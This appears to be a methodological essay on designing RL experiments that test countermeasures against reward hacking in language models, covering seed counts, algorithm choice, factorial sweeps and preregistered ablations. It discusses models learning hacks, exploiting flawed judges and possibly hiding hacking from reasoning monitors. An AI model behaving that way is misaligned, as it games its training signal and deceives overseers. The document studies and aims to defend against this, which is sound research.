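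Candel and van Breukelen (2026) discuss the same problem for medical trials in *Efficient design of partially nested randomized trials*, since researchers must choose a design before they know the variances. They could average over a prior distribution of plausible values, or start the trial and adjust the design after an interim analysis, which suits short training runs well. Candel and van Breukelen prefer a simpler method, maximin, which chooses the design that does best under the worst plausible values. If σ_A could be anything up to 0.4, the maximin design assumes 0.4 and has about two pairs per algorithm. This guarantees a minimum precision but uses too much compute on tuning if σ_A turns out to be small.

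They also describe a design that stays as close as possible to the best one across a range of σ_A values. If σ_A is between 0.1 and 0.4, the best number of pairs is between 2.2 and 8.9. Four or five pairs need at most 16% more runs than the best design for any σ_A in that range, so four or five is a sensible default when each new algorithm takes about ten tuning runs.

The case for more settings and fewer seeds is stronger when the settings are badly tuned. Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, trained agents for robotics, navigation and Atari games on recorded data. In 92% of 731 combinations of algorithm and dataset, results varied more between hyperparameter configurations than between seeds. Among the best quarter of configurations, the two kinds of variation were about equal. The researchers measured performance,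 not the effect of a countermeasure. If the effects of countermeasures vary in a similar way, equal variances would be a reasonable guess for well-tuned algorithms, which again means about two pairs each.

### How a second algorithm changes the odds

In the variance model, a countermeasure's effect is a number. Researchers often ask a simpler question, which is whether the countermeasure works generally or only in the setup where someone first tested it. *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market* describes replication as updating the probability that a hypothesis is true, towards 100% after a success and towards 0% after a failure. The probabilities below are illustrative, since nobody has measured them.

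Suppose a countermeasure that works generally has a 0.9 chance of succeeding under a second algorithm, while one that is specific to its setup has a 0.3 chance. Success then triples the odds that it works generally:

$$\frac{P(\text{general} \mid \text{success})}{P(\text{specific} \mid \text{success})} = \frac{0.9}{0.3}\times\frac{P(\text{general})}{P(\text{specific})}$$

If the extra run succeeds, someone who started at 50% should move to 75%. A failure is more informative because it divides the odds by 7 (0.7/0.1), lowering the probability from 50% to about 13%.

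Repeating the experiment with a close relative of the first algorithm is a weaker test. If a setup-specific countermeasure would succeed there with probability 0.7, success multiplies the odds by only 1.3 and raises the probability from 50% to 56%. It would take more than four independent successes of this kind to match one success under an unrelated algorithm.

Another seed of the original setup can show that the first result wasn't a fluke, but not whether the countermeasure works generally or only in that setup, because success is likely either way. Suppose there is a 40% chance that it works generally, a 40% chance that it is setup-specific and a 20% chance that it doesn't work at all. If it doesn't work, a run would still look successful a fifth of the time. One more successful seed lowers the chance of a fluke to 5% and raises the other two probabilities to 47% each. Success under an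 unrelated algorithm would raise the probability that the countermeasure works generally to 69%. Extra seeds are therefore the better use of compute while a fluke is still plausible.

Isager, van Aert and colleagues note in *Deciding What to Replicate* (2021) that when a replication changes the method or context, an inconsistent result may come from the change and doesn't necessarily show that the original finding was false. A failure under a new algorithm may also come from poor tuning, so researchers should check that the model learns the task under that algorithm with the loophole closed before they divide the odds by 7.

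### Related algorithms

The variance model assumes that algorithms are independent draws from a larger population, but researchers choose them because they are popular or included in a library. EGAP's field-experiment guide, *10 Things to Know About Multisite or Block-Randomized Trials*, distinguishes between sites that researchers choose and natural groupings, and notes that the difference can affect how to estimate the variance. When researchers have picked the algorithms, it is safest to report the effect under each one and apply any average only to those algorithms.

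Popular algorithms also have a lot in common. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) derives REINFORCE and GRPO-type methods as special cases of one estimator, and its GRPO-type version uses the leave-one-out average that defines RLOO. The link is easy to check. For a group of G responses,

$$r_i - \bar r = \frac{G-1}{G}\,\big(r_i - \bar r_{-i}\big)$$

where r̄ is the average reward of the whole group and r̄₋ᵢ is the average without response i. With 16 responses, GRPO's advantage before rescaling is exactly 15/16 of RLOO's. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) groups GRPO with DAPO, and *Group Policy Gradient* (2025) describes REINFORCE++, another popular method, as effectively PPO with normalized advantages and no value function.

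If the departures A_j have a correlation of ρ, then a algorithms are worth only

$$a_{\text{eff}} = \frac{a}{1+(a-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.7, again an illustrative figure, three algorithms count as 1.25, and no number of relatives could count as more than 1.43. The standard error for three algorithms with five pairs each rises from 15 to 21 points, barely better than the 22 points from spending all 60 runs on one algorithm. The best number of pairs per algorithm rises from 4.5 to about 8, because a new relative adds less information for the same tuning cost.

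How closely two algorithms are related depends on the countermeasure being tested. GRPO and RLOO are nearly the same method, yet their hack rates differed by 14 to 20 points in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*. GRPO's rescaling can cancel a small penalty on detected hacks, so a penalty that worked under either GRPO or RLOO is worth testing under the other. DAPO also rescales, so adding it to a GRPO run would give less evidence about that risk. For a countermeasure that changes only the prompt, there is no obvious reason to expect the rescaling to matter, and PPO might be a better second test because it assigns credit to individual tokens.

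*Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) uses two training algorithms, GRPO and RLOO. For a study of rewards, this pair tests more than GRPO and DAPO would, but it doesn't include methods with a value function.

### Matching the developer's algorithm

A developer that trains with one algorithm needs to know the effect under that algorithm, and the average over others may be a poor guide. Raudenbush and Liu warn that when a treatment's effects vary widely, a small positive average can hide harmful effects at some sites.

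Suppose a group has 60 runs and wants to predict the effect for a developer that uses PPO, with σ_A at 0.2 and σ_s at 0.4. If it tunes PPO and trains 25 pairs, the standard error is 8 points. If it trains five pairs under each of three other algorithms, the prediction error is

$$\sqrt{\sigma_A^2\left(1+\frac{1}{a}\right)+\frac{\sigma_s^2}{a\,n}} \approx 25 \text{ points}$$

Even unlimited runs with unlimited other algorithms would leave an error of 20 points, because we still wouldn't know how far PPO differs from the average. Testing with the developer's algorithm is clearly better when that choice is public and likely to last. Testing a range of algorithms is more useful when developers keep their methods secret, change them often or use different ones from each other.

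Breadth also matters less for claims about an effect's direction than for claims about its size. If effects are normally distributed across algorithms and σ_A is 20 points, a countermeasure that reduces hacking by 60 points on average would make it worse under about one algorithm in a thousand. If the average reduction is only 20 points, the countermeasure would make hacking worse under one in six. A group can therefore save runs by claiming only that a countermeasure reduces hacking, if that is all its readers need to know.

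### Which runs are worth buying

More precise knowledge is valuable only if it could change what someone does. Isager and colleagues define a claim's replication value as the value of knowing whether it is true, multiplied by the current uncertainty about it. This corresponds to the expected value of perfect information in decision theory, which is an upper limit because no real replication removes all uncertainty. They recommend choosing the replication with the largest gain per dollar.

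For example, suppose a developer that often changes its training setup is deciding whether to adopt a countermeasure. It gains $40,000 by adopting the countermeasure if it works generally and loses $60,000 if it doesn't. The developer should adopt it only if the probability that it works generally is above 60%. If the probability is 50%, the developer should not adopt it, and finding out for certain whether it works generally would be worth $20,000.

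A test under an unrelated algorithm has a 60% chance of success, and success would raise the probability to 75%. Adoption would then have an expected gain of $15,000, so the test is worth 60% of that, or $9,000. A test under a closely related algorithm is worth nothing because the developer would decline to adopt whatever the result. Success would raise the probability only to 56%, and failure would lower it to 25%. Running another seed of the original setup wouldn't change the decision either.

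The table continues the example with more unrelated algorithms, assuming that each earlier test succeeded.

| Algorithm tested | Probability before the test | After success | After failure | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 50% | 75% | 13% | $9,000 |
| Third | 75% | 90% | 30% | $7,500 |
| Fourth | 90% | 96% | 56% | $600 |

Ten tuning runs and five pairs cost about $820, and a week of a researcher's time to set up the algorithm adds $3,000, for a total of about $3,820. Testing a second and third algorithm is worth that much, but testing a fourth is not. After a fourth success, testing a fifth would be worth nothing, because even a failure would leave the probability at 79%, above the developer's threshold.

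When to stop depends on the stakes. If the gains and losses were a hundred times larger, the fourth test would be worth $60,000. *How can we make sound replication decisions?* (Davis-Stober, Sarafoglou and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a vaccine intended for billions of people, where the potential harm justifies large and expensive replications. It contrasts this with treating published papers as a conversation between scientists, in which readers expect some results to fail and direct replication isn't a priority. By the same reasoning, expensive replication is easier to justify for a countermeasure that a developer plans to rely on than for an exploratory paper about a new kind of monitor, at least until someone wants to use the monitor.

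Replication also uses resources that could go to new research, and *Epistemic Functions of Replicability in Experimental Sciences* counts this opportunity cost alongside the direct costs. If the group already has a control arm, the 20 runs for a second algorithm could instead test two new countermeasures with ten seeds each. That may be a better use of the runs when the original countermeasure barely worked and nobody intends to adopt it.

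The same reasoning gives different answers for the four kinds of claim. Once a well-checked run has shown that a behaviour can occur, no result under another algorithm could disprove it. For a claim about one stated setup, the whole budget should go to running more seeds.

A second and third algorithm are most valuable for testing a claim that a countermeasure works across setups. But they compete with runs on other environments and base models, where the effect could also vary. Omi and colleagues compared ten algorithms on 57 datasets, then drew smaller benchmarks at random. A different algorithm came first in about 25% of the 10-dataset benchmarks and 15% of the 20-dataset ones. If countermeasures depend on the environment to a similar degree, a second environment could add more evidence than a third algorithm.

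Extra runs on a small model soon add little evidence about frontier models. Suppose the frontier effect differs from the small-model average with a standard deviation of 30 points. An estimate of the frontier effect from three algorithms, with five pairs of runs each, then has an error of 34 points. Doubling the budget to six algorithms and 120 runs reduces the error only to 32 points. A few pairs of runs on a much larger model would be more informative, but each pair could use more compute than the whole small-model study.

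## Sensitivity sweeps aimed at a few settings

In a full grid, most runs go to combinations of settings where the result is unlikely to change. A sensitivity sweep saves runs by testing only some combinations. Researchers can change one setting at a time, test a balanced subset of the combinations, or start with the settings most likely to break the result and stop once the answer is clear.

### One setting at a time

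Suppose a penalty on detected hacks works for a model trained with GRPO, and a group wants to know whether it would also work with a different algorithm, KL coefficient (β), learning rate or model size. With two options for each, and the penalty on or off, there are 32 combinations. Changing one setting at a time takes only ten, because the original configuration and its four variations are each run with and without the penalty. Krishnamachari recommends starting this way when there are many parameters and little time.

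In *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models with GRPO and found that models trained on a benchmark's training questions did almost as well on its test questions as models trained on the test questions themselves. They then checked this finding with DAPO, a Llama model, other subjects and other KL coefficients, and the gap between the two groups' scores stayed small each time. This makes it unlikely that the finding is specific to GRPO. However, the error bars in their main results come from evaluating each trained model ten times, so they don't show how much the gap would vary between training runs.

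A sweep that changes one setting at a time can miss a failure that requires two changes. If the penalty fails only when the learning rate is high and β is zero, changing only one of them won't reveal the failure. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) trained small models on text puzzles and measured how often a rare action had to succeed before a model learned it. With both a KL penalty and GRPO's division by the standard deviation, models needed about as many successes as with neither, so the effects of these two common settings didn't simply add up.

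These sweeps are also imprecise, because each comparison uses only the runs from two settings. *Deep Adaptive Bayesian Screening* (2026) tested 25 variations on a training recipe, which scored between 0.254 and 0.315, compared with 0.276 for the original. But the original recipe's five seeds ranged from 0.224 to 0.362. The sweep shows that no variation was disastrous, but it could have missed one that lowered the score by 10%.

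### Half of the combinations

A fractional factorial design changes several settings at once, in a balanced subset of the combinations. Each option appears in half of the runs, and equally often alongside each option of every other setting, so every run contributes to every comparison.

Sengupta (2026), in *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, used such a design to test five published improvements in a language model with about 51 million parameters. The improvements were an attention gate (G), the Muon optimizer (M), extra normalization (S), expert layers that send each token to a few small subnetworks (E), and a hybrid design that replaces six of the eight attention layers with a recurrent memory (H). Each can be on or off, which gives 32 combinations. Sengupta trained 16 of these combinations with two seeds each, for 32 runs.

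To choose the 16, code each switch as +1 if it is on and −1 if it is off, and keep the combinations that satisfy

$$x_G\,x_M\,x_S\,x_E\,x_H = +1$$

These are the combinations with one, three or all five switches on. The effect of a switch is the average loss of the 16 runs with it on minus the average loss of the 16 runs with it off.

The expert layers reduced the loss by 0.098, Muon by 0.051, the hybrid by 0.037 and the extra normalization by 0.019. The gate made almost no difference on average, but it lowered the loss by 0.019 when Sengupta added it alone to the plain model, so anyone testing one change at a time would have recommended it. Some of the other gains overlapped too. If three-way interactions are negligible, Muon reduced the loss by 0.063 without the hybrid but by only 0.038 with it.

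That assumption is necessary because of aliasing, which means the chosen combinations can't distinguish between certain effects. Since the five codes always multiply to +1, the code for G always equals the product of the codes for M, S, E and H. The gate's measured effect therefore includes any four-way interaction among the other switches. Likewise, the measured interaction between G and M includes any three-way interaction among S, E and H. More seeds can't separate these effects, because every repeat has the same overlap, so separating them would require running some of the 16 untested combinations.

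The second seed did help to measure the noise. With one run per combination, Sengupta first used Lenth's method, which estimates noise from the spread of the measured effects and assumes that most of the true effects are zero. This gave a standard deviation of about 0.020 between runs, and only the expert layers, Muon and the hybrid stood out. Repeated runs gave a standard deviation of 0.0036. With this lower estimate, the extra normalization and six of the ten pairwise interactions, which Lenth's method had counted as noise, also stood out.

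### The same design for reward hacking

The five switches in a hacking experiment could be the penalty (on or off), the algorithm (GRPO or RLOO), β (0 or 0.3), the learning rate (the tuned value or three times that) and the model size (0.6 or 4 billion parameters). At 12 GPU-hours each, 32 runs take 384 GPU-hours and cost about $1,300 to $2,600, roughly a third as much as the 90-run grid. Runs on the smaller model should take less than 12 GPU-hours. The group also has to find a good learning rate for each algorithm at each model size. If it has done so only for its original setup, the other three combinations add about 30 tuning runs, nearly as many as the sweep.

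The larger problem is noise. In Sengupta's experiment, the biggest effect was 27 times the standard deviation between runs. When a run either hacks or doesn't, and both are equally likely, the standard deviation is 0.5, so even the largest possible effect is only twice the noise. For N runs with a standard deviation of σ, the standard errors are

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{main effect}} = \frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt N}, \qquad \mathrm{SE}_{\text{difference between two effects}} = \frac{4\sigma}{\sqrt N}$$

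With 32 runs, the penalty's average effect has a standard error of about 18 percentage points, and the difference between its effects under GRPO and RLOO has a standard error of about 35 points. An effect must be about 2.8 times its standard error to have an 80% chance of being detected. The sweep could therefore detect an average reduction of 50 points, but it could reliably detect a difference between algorithms only if the penalty worked almost perfectly under one and not at all under the other.

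The noise is lower when most runs behave alike. With hack rates near 10%, for example, the two standard errors fall to about 11 and 21 points. Even then, the design can detect only large failures, because it has just eight penalized runs under each algorithm. If none hack under GRPO and four hack under RLOO, Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.08. Five hacking runs under RLOO are needed to reach p = 0.03.

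The table compares ways to measure how the penalty's effect depends on the other four settings, again with a standard deviation of 0.5.

| Design | Runs | Standard error of a difference between two effects | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One setting at a time, 3 seeds | 30 | 58 points | Misses failures that take two changes |
| One setting at a time, 8 seeds | 80 | 35 points | Misses failures that take two changes |
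| Half of the combinations, 2 seeds | 32 | 35 points | Aliasing |
| All 32 combinations, 1 seed | 32 | 35 points | No repeated runs |

Aliasing is more dangerous for hacking than for loss, because all-or-nothing outcomes can produce large three-way interactions. Suppose neither the penalty nor the algorithm affects hacking, and a model hacks only if β is zero, the learning rate is high and the model is the larger one. In the half design, only two combinations meet all three conditions. If one of them uses the penalty with RLOO, the other uses GRPO without the penalty. The group would then report a large interaction that doesn't exist, because the penalty would appear to reduce hacking by 25 points under GRPO and increase it by 25 points under RLOO.

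Testing all 32 combinations once avoids this without extra runs. It provides no repeats for measuring noise, which was a serious problem in Sengupta's experiment. But repeats matter less here because the standard deviation of a yes-or-no outcome follows from the hack rate and can't exceed 0.5. For this sweep, one seed in every combination is probably better than two seeds in half of them.

Aliasing gets worse as a sweep runs a smaller fraction of the possible combinations. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) reports testing four components of a coding agent in 8 of the 16 possible combinations. The researchers chose this over a one-at-a-time test because two components might help only when used together. Their design separates each component's own effect from the pairwise interactions, but it doesn't separate all the pairwise interactions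 from each other. In a hacking experiment, the interaction between the penalty and the algorithm could be aliased with the one between β and the learning rate. Both interactions are plausible, and the sweep is meant to measure the first.

### Testing the most threatening settings first

A developer may care less about the average effect across settings than about whether any reasonable setting breaks the countermeasure. A sequential sweep looks for such a setting and stops when it finds one. For example, the group could take the new settings in order and follow these steps for each:

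1. Train two models without the penalty. If neither hacks, this setting is a poor test of the penalty, so move on.
2. Train up to five models with the penalty, and stop as soon as two of them hack.
3. If two hack, train five new models with the penalty. If at least two of those also hack, end the sweep and report that the penalty fails in this setting.

If the penalty fails in 60% of runs in some setting, steps 2 and 3 detect this 83% of the time. If it fails in only 10% of runs everywhere, testing four settings produces a false alarm less than 3% of the time. However, steps 2 and 3 miss a moderate failure rate of 30% more than three quarters of the time.

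If none of the four settings leads to step 3, testing them takes at most 28 runs, which cost about $1,150 at the low GPU price. If the penalty fails in the first setting, the sweep ends after about ten runs. The group has to state the rule before it starts, because otherwise it could explain away two failures as bad luck or keep adding runs until the hack rate looks acceptable.

The order of the tests should depend on how many runs each takes as well as how likely it is to reveal a failure. Suppose a higher learning rate has a 25% chance of breaking the penalty and takes seven runs to test, while a new algorithm has a 40% chance but takes 17 runs because it needs tuning. If testing stops at the first failure, starting with the learning rate takes an average of 7 + 0.75 × 17, or about 20 runs, while starting with the algorithm takes 17 + 0.6 × 7, or about 21. In general, the setting with the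 highest chance of failure per run should come first.

Researchers can also do a factorial sweep in stages. *Staged Factorial Screening for Budget-Constrained Micro-Pretraining* (Chavarro Polania, 2026) first tested five settings of a small language model in 16 of 32 combinations, with training runs of two, five and ten minutes. It then repeated the five- and ten-minute screens with five seeds per combination and ran a few promising combinations for longer. The setting that controls how early the learning rate starts to fall seemed to matter in the single-seed two-minute runs. Its effect was indistinguishable from zero in the repeated runs, although those runs were also longer.

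The later stages also changed the ranking. The combination with the best average after ten minutes came third of four after an hour. On a different computer with a different GPU, it came last at both lengths. A short screen was good at identifying settings that did serious harm early in training, but not at choosing the combination that would eventually do best. In three of five attempts, 16 randomly chosen runs found a combination at least as good as the original screen's best. A group that only wants an example of a setting that breaks its countermeasure could also try random combinations, but it would learn less about the cause.

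### Settings most likely to break a result

The best candidates are settings that give the model more opportunities to learn the hack. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues offer a way to estimate this before training. In GRPO, a group of responses teaches the model a new action only if at least one response uses it and succeeds. If the untrained model does this with probability p in each response, a run with G groups of N responses should start with about

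$$G\,\big[1-(1-p)^N\big]$$

useful groups. In 400 of their runs, about 35 expected groups gave even odds of learning the action, and about 80 gave a 90% chance. Their models had only about 11 million parameters, so the exact numbers probably don't apply to Qwen3-4B. The count can still help to rank settings. If a hack starts at 0.1% and each group has 16 responses, doubling the number of groups from 3,200 to 6,400 raises the count from 51 to 102.

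Longer training is therefore one of the most useful tests. After the standard amount of training, Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues' models never learned an action that appeared in only 1 of 232 relevant decisions in their original training data. With four or eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned it. A countermeasure that makes successful hacks rarer could also delay hacking without preventing it. Continuing finished runs takes less compute than starting new ones, but the extra steps may change very little if the learning rate has fallen close to zero, so a fair test needs a learning-rate schedule planned for the longer run.

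The number of responses per prompt also matters, but its effect depends on whether the total number of responses changes with it. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), *SimHack*, trained Qwen3 models in a coding environment much like Wong and colleagues'. They increased the total, and found that more responses per prompt could make hacking take over sooner. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues divided a fixed total into fewer, larger groups, and found that this made learning a rare action less likely.

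A higher learning rate is an obvious setting to test, since it reversed the direction of training's effect on hacking in the multiplication experiment. A lower one can make a countermeasure look better than it is. In most of Deng and colleagues' four-billion-parameter runs with a learning rate of 0.00003, hacking seems never to have become dominant before training ended, though it often did at their usual rate of 0.00007.

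β should be tested at zero and at a high value, for different reasons. At zero, nothing but the countermeasure holds the model back. At a high value, the KL penalty may prevent hacking by itself, in which case the control arm will show that the setting is uninformative. If models still hack, a high β tests whether they hide it better from monitors that read their reasoning.

The second algorithm should differ from the original in a way that could affect the countermeasure. In *Wrong the Same Way*, training with GRPO began to increase hacking once about 27% of the problems shared a wrong answer, but with exact gradients and plain SGD the threshold was about 7%. A test at 15% would therefore have shown an increase in hacking with SGD but not with GRPO. The learning rates also differed, so the algorithm may not be the only cause of the gap.

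The starting model can matter as well. In *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested common reinforcement learning techniques separately in one codebase, using pretrained Qwen3 models and versions trained to follow instructions. They found most techniques sensitive to the model, data, reward or hyperparameters. For example, averaging the loss over tokens instead of whole responses worked well for the pretrained models but did little for the instruction-trained ones. If compute allows a fifth test, a different kind of starting model is a good choice.

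### Ending runs early

Stopping unpromising runs saves a lot of compute when the goal is to find the best recipe. Fang and colleagues had an AI agent check each run every 15 minutes and stop it if it seemed unlikely to beat the best one so far. The agent stopped 62% of runs and saved an estimated 40–60% of GPU time. But stopping runs for low reward would distort the measured effect of a countermeasure, because a model that avoids a reward-raising hack also gets less reward.

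The outcome of an RL run is also hard to predict. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) gave language models and other forecasters the first 20% of each of 682 real training runs. In pretraining sweeps, continuing only the run chosen by the best forecaster came very close to the best final loss, with about two thirds less training than completing every run. In RL sweeps, forecasts were no better than continuing whichever runs were ahead. The best general-purpose monitor caught only 41% of failing runs when allowed one false alarm per five healthy runs. Khatri and colleagues predicted final RL performance accurately from early training, but they predicted pass rates, which tend to rise smoothly. Hacking, however, can stay near zero for most of a run and then take over within a few dozen steps.

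The group can usually end a run early and count it as a failure once the model has hacked in most of its responses for a while. In Wong and colleagues' first experiment, unprotected models found the hack after 80 to 100 of 200 steps, so stopping early could save nearly half the compute in the control arm. Runs in which the model hasn't hacked need to continue to the end, because some models may still find the hack.

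Researchers who record when hacking takes over also need a rule for runs where it never does. Deng and colleagues define the onset as the first step at which at least half of the responses are hacks, and for their evaluation they assign the last step to runs that never reach that threshold. In a test of a countermeasure, this rule would make one that permanently prevented the onset look as if it had only delayed it until the last step. It is better to record only that the onset, if any, comes after the end of training.

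### Sweeping a small model and checking a large one

A group can save more by running the sweep on a small model, then testing one or two settings on a larger one. Deng and colleagues' simulator shows how well this can work. They trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model ten times under one recipe and recorded whether each response was correct, a hack or neither. From these records they fitted a simple model of how success or hacking on one problem changes behaviour on others, and used it to predict when hacking would take over in a four-billion-parameter model under eight recipes. The recipes varied the order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of responses per prompt.

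The predicted onsets had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the real ones. Using five real runs of each recipe to predict the ranking of five other runs gave a correlation of only 0.67, which shows how noisy five seeds can be. The ten small runs took about 133 GPU-hours on A100s, while 40 large runs would have taken about 1,960.

The actual compute saving is smaller than those figures, because the simulator also requires an estimate of how often the untrained large model hacks each problem. To get this, Deng and colleagues sampled 1,024 answers to each of 992 problems, about as many responses as 20 training runs produce, though they had to do this only once and it required no training. The results are also limited to eight recipes that all used GRPO, the same loophole and the same collection of problems, with no countermeasures. The simulator calculates advantages the way GRPO does, so it would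 need changes to predict results under RLOO or PPO.

Sweeps over algorithms are less likely to transfer. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, compared training methods on school mathematics using Qwen2.5 models of several sizes. The ranking of five methods that learn from fixed data almost completely reversed between 1.5 billion and seven billion parameters. SimPO, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers without a reference model, went from last to first. The ranking at three billion parameters was still similar to the one at 1.5 billion, so a group that checked its small-model results at twice the size would have missed the reversal.

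For the largest models, Li trained small adapters instead of all the weights, so either model size or the training method could explain the results. Li trained three-billion-parameter models both ways and found little difference, which makes size the likelier cause. But Li couldn't test whether adapters matter only in larger models, because the hardware couldn't handle training all the weights at seven billion parameters.

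These were accuracy results, but the ranking of algorithms by hack rate can also change, as it did for DAPO and GRPO in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*. A countermeasure may also behave differently in a larger model, which could find other loopholes or learn to fool a monitor that a smaller model couldn't.

The best settings for the large-model check are the original one and the one that did the most damage in the small sweep. Running each with and without the countermeasure, on three seeds, takes 12 runs. If each run takes ten times as long as a Qwen3-4B run, the check costs about $4,900, almost four times as much as the 32-run sweep. The sweep is then mainly useful for choosing which settings to test on the large model.

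Using a small-model sweep to choose settings for a large model helps only if the most damaging setting tends to stay the same as models grow. If the rankings of four settings on the two models were unrelated, the small model's worst setting would also be the large model's worst only a quarter of the time. Testing the small model's two worst settings on the large model would include the large model's worst half the time. A group that sees the ranking change between its own small models should therefore spend less on the small sweep and more on large-model runs, or limit its claim to the sizes it tested.

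## Preregistered key ablations

A sweep searches for a setting that breaks a countermeasure. It takes fewer runs to pick the one change most likely to break the countermeasure, write down the expected result, and run only that test. An ablation removes or changes one part of a setup to see whether the result still holds. Preregistration means recording the hypothesis, planned runs, outcome measure and analysis before training starts. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023) adds that a public platform should time-stamp the plan and that researchers should report any divergence from it.

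### Testing nine settings and reporting the best

Suppose a countermeasure does nothing, and a team tests it under three algorithms and three KL coefficients. If the nine tests are independent and each has a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one is

$$1 - 0.95^9 \approx 0.37$$

A team that reports only its best setting would therefore have a publishable result more than a third of the time. The risk is lower for small experiments in which each run either succeeds or fails. With five seeds per arm, Fisher's exact test gives a false positive at most 2.1% of the time, so the chance of at least one across nine settings is at most 18%. But the risk rises again if the team can choose its outcome measure after seeing the results, for example by deciding whether a collapsed run counts as a failure.

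One remedy is to divide the significance threshold by the number of tests, which for nine tests lowers it from 0.05 to 0.0056. Five seeds per arm can't reach that, because even a perfect split gives p = 0.008. With six seeds per arm, a perfect split gives p = 0.002, but a single exception pushes p above the threshold. If the team instead names one setting in advance as the real test, the threshold stays at 0.05, and the team can still run the other eight settings and report them as exploratory.

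*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) measured the benefit of preregistration when researchers use language models to label data. Its two tasks had no true effect, so any finding came from trying different configurations. Registering a configuration and repeating it on the first eligible model released afterwards would have stopped 73.9% of the false findings on one task and 72.7% on the other. The equivalent for a training experiment is to register the best of the nine settings and repeat it with new seeds.

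### Ten runs with recorded predictions

Lyu and colleagues' study of exploitable judges shows how much a few well-chosen runs can add to the evidence. They tested whether the first exploit is predicted by exposure, which is the model's production rate for a nonsense answer times the judge's acceptance rate. This required varying one rate while holding the other fixed. They also had to make the nonsense answers more common, because only 19 of 174,760 responses from their untrained model matched any of the 14 patterns they studied.

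They did both by planting the patterns in the fine-tuning data that produced their starting models. They randomly divided the patterns into three groups and rotated three doses across three seeds in a Latin square, so that each group got each dose once and each seed included every dose.

| Pattern group | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3% | 1.2% | 4.0% |
| B | 1.2% | 4.0% | 0.3% |
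| C | 4.0% | 0.3% | 1.2% |

The judge accepts a given string at the same rate regardless of seed, so the rotation changes how often the model produces a pattern while holding the judge's weakness fixed. But each arrangement of doses has only one seed, so if a different pattern wins against the same judge in seed 1, the cause could be the doses or ordinary seed noise.

All 36 main runs used GRPO. Of these, 24 combined four judges with hard and easy problems, nine tested three further judges on hard problems, and three were controls without planted patterns. Lyu and colleagues recorded every exposure score before training. From the 12 runs in which an exploit took hold, they then fitted a rule for the timing:

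$$\text{onset step} \approx \frac{281}{\text{exposure}^{1.03}}$$

Exposure here is the expected number of rewarded nonsense answers per training step, so doubling it roughly halves the time until the model learns the exploit.

Before training ten more models, they recorded their predictions of which pattern would win and a 90% window for when. Four of these runs repeated main runs with one pattern blocked, chosen so that exposure and the judge's acceptance rate predicted different winners. The other six used new starting models with only two planted patterns, which made up 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning data. In each pair, the model produced one pattern more often and the judge accepted the other more often.

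| Runs | Runs with an exploit | Exposure correct | Judge's acceptance rate alone correct | Model's production rate alone correct | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 main runs | 12 | 12 | 6 | 2 | 175 |
| 4 with one pattern blocked | 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 16 |
| 6 with two patterns | 6 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 14 |

The ten later runs provide more evidence than their number suggests, because a run only helps to choose between two explanations if they predict different results. No exploit took hold in 24 of the 36 main runs, so there was no winner to predict. In six of the other 12, exposure and the judge's acceptance rate predicted the same winner. The remaining six favoured exposure over acceptance rate, as did seven of the ten later runs. Two of those seven add less evidence because they had the same winner as the main run they repeated. The later runs took about 30 GPU-hours, compared with 175 for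 the main runs.

Suppose that when two explanations favour different patterns, the correct explanation's pattern wins 90% of the time and the other wins 10%. Each such run then multiplies the odds by 9 in favour of the explanation whose pattern wins. Runs in which both explanations favour the same pattern don't change the odds, no matter how many there are.

In the one case where the prediction failed, the judge accepted the predicted pattern on 30% of problems, compared with 26% of the starting model's answers overall. GRPO gives little reinforcement to a pattern that does barely better than average.

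The six successes out of six are somewhat less impressive than they look. Lyu and colleagues trained a two-pattern model only if exposure agreed with a second score that accounts for the judge's average acceptance. That rule would have excluded the case that failed. The six runs also cover only three pairs of patterns. All six exploits took hold inside their windows, but each window covered roughly a third of the run, and every exploit came before the predicted step.

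The study also shows how to change a plan openly. For one planned pair, the two explanations had to disagree in at least 90% of resampled datasets, but did so in only 55% to 66%. The rules let the researchers rebuild each starting model once. When the rebuilt models also failed, they trained none of them and switched to another pair before any two-pattern run had finished.

All of this evidence comes from one training algorithm without a KL penalty. Exploits took hold only on hard problems, where GRPO gives an accepted exploit about 2.6 times the advantage it gets on easy ones. Lyu and colleagues calculated that without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the advantage would still be about twice as large on hard problems as on easy ones. A group using RLOO could therefore register the prediction that exploits will again take hold only on hard problems, and test it in a few runs.

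### Preregistered work on countermeasures and weak tests

In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) preregistered a test of a countermeasure to reward hacking in Wong and colleagues' coding environment and in a number puzzle. The countermeasure applies a reliable check, such as the full test suite, to only some of the answers that pass a flawed check. They varied which answers to check and what reward to give a caught hack. Before each comparison, they committed to the arms, the main measure and the decision rule.

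The clearest ablation changed only the reward for a caught hack. In the coding environment, a failing answer earns 0.5 points. If every passing answer in a group is a hack and the check catches them all, giving each hack 0.5 points too makes all the advantages zero, so the model learns nothing from the group. Giving each hack −2.5 instead reverses the original advantages and pushes the model away from hacking. When the reliable check covered the eight groups with the fewest passing answers at each step, hacking ended at 46.37% with the 0.5 reward and 0.04% with the −2.5 penalty.

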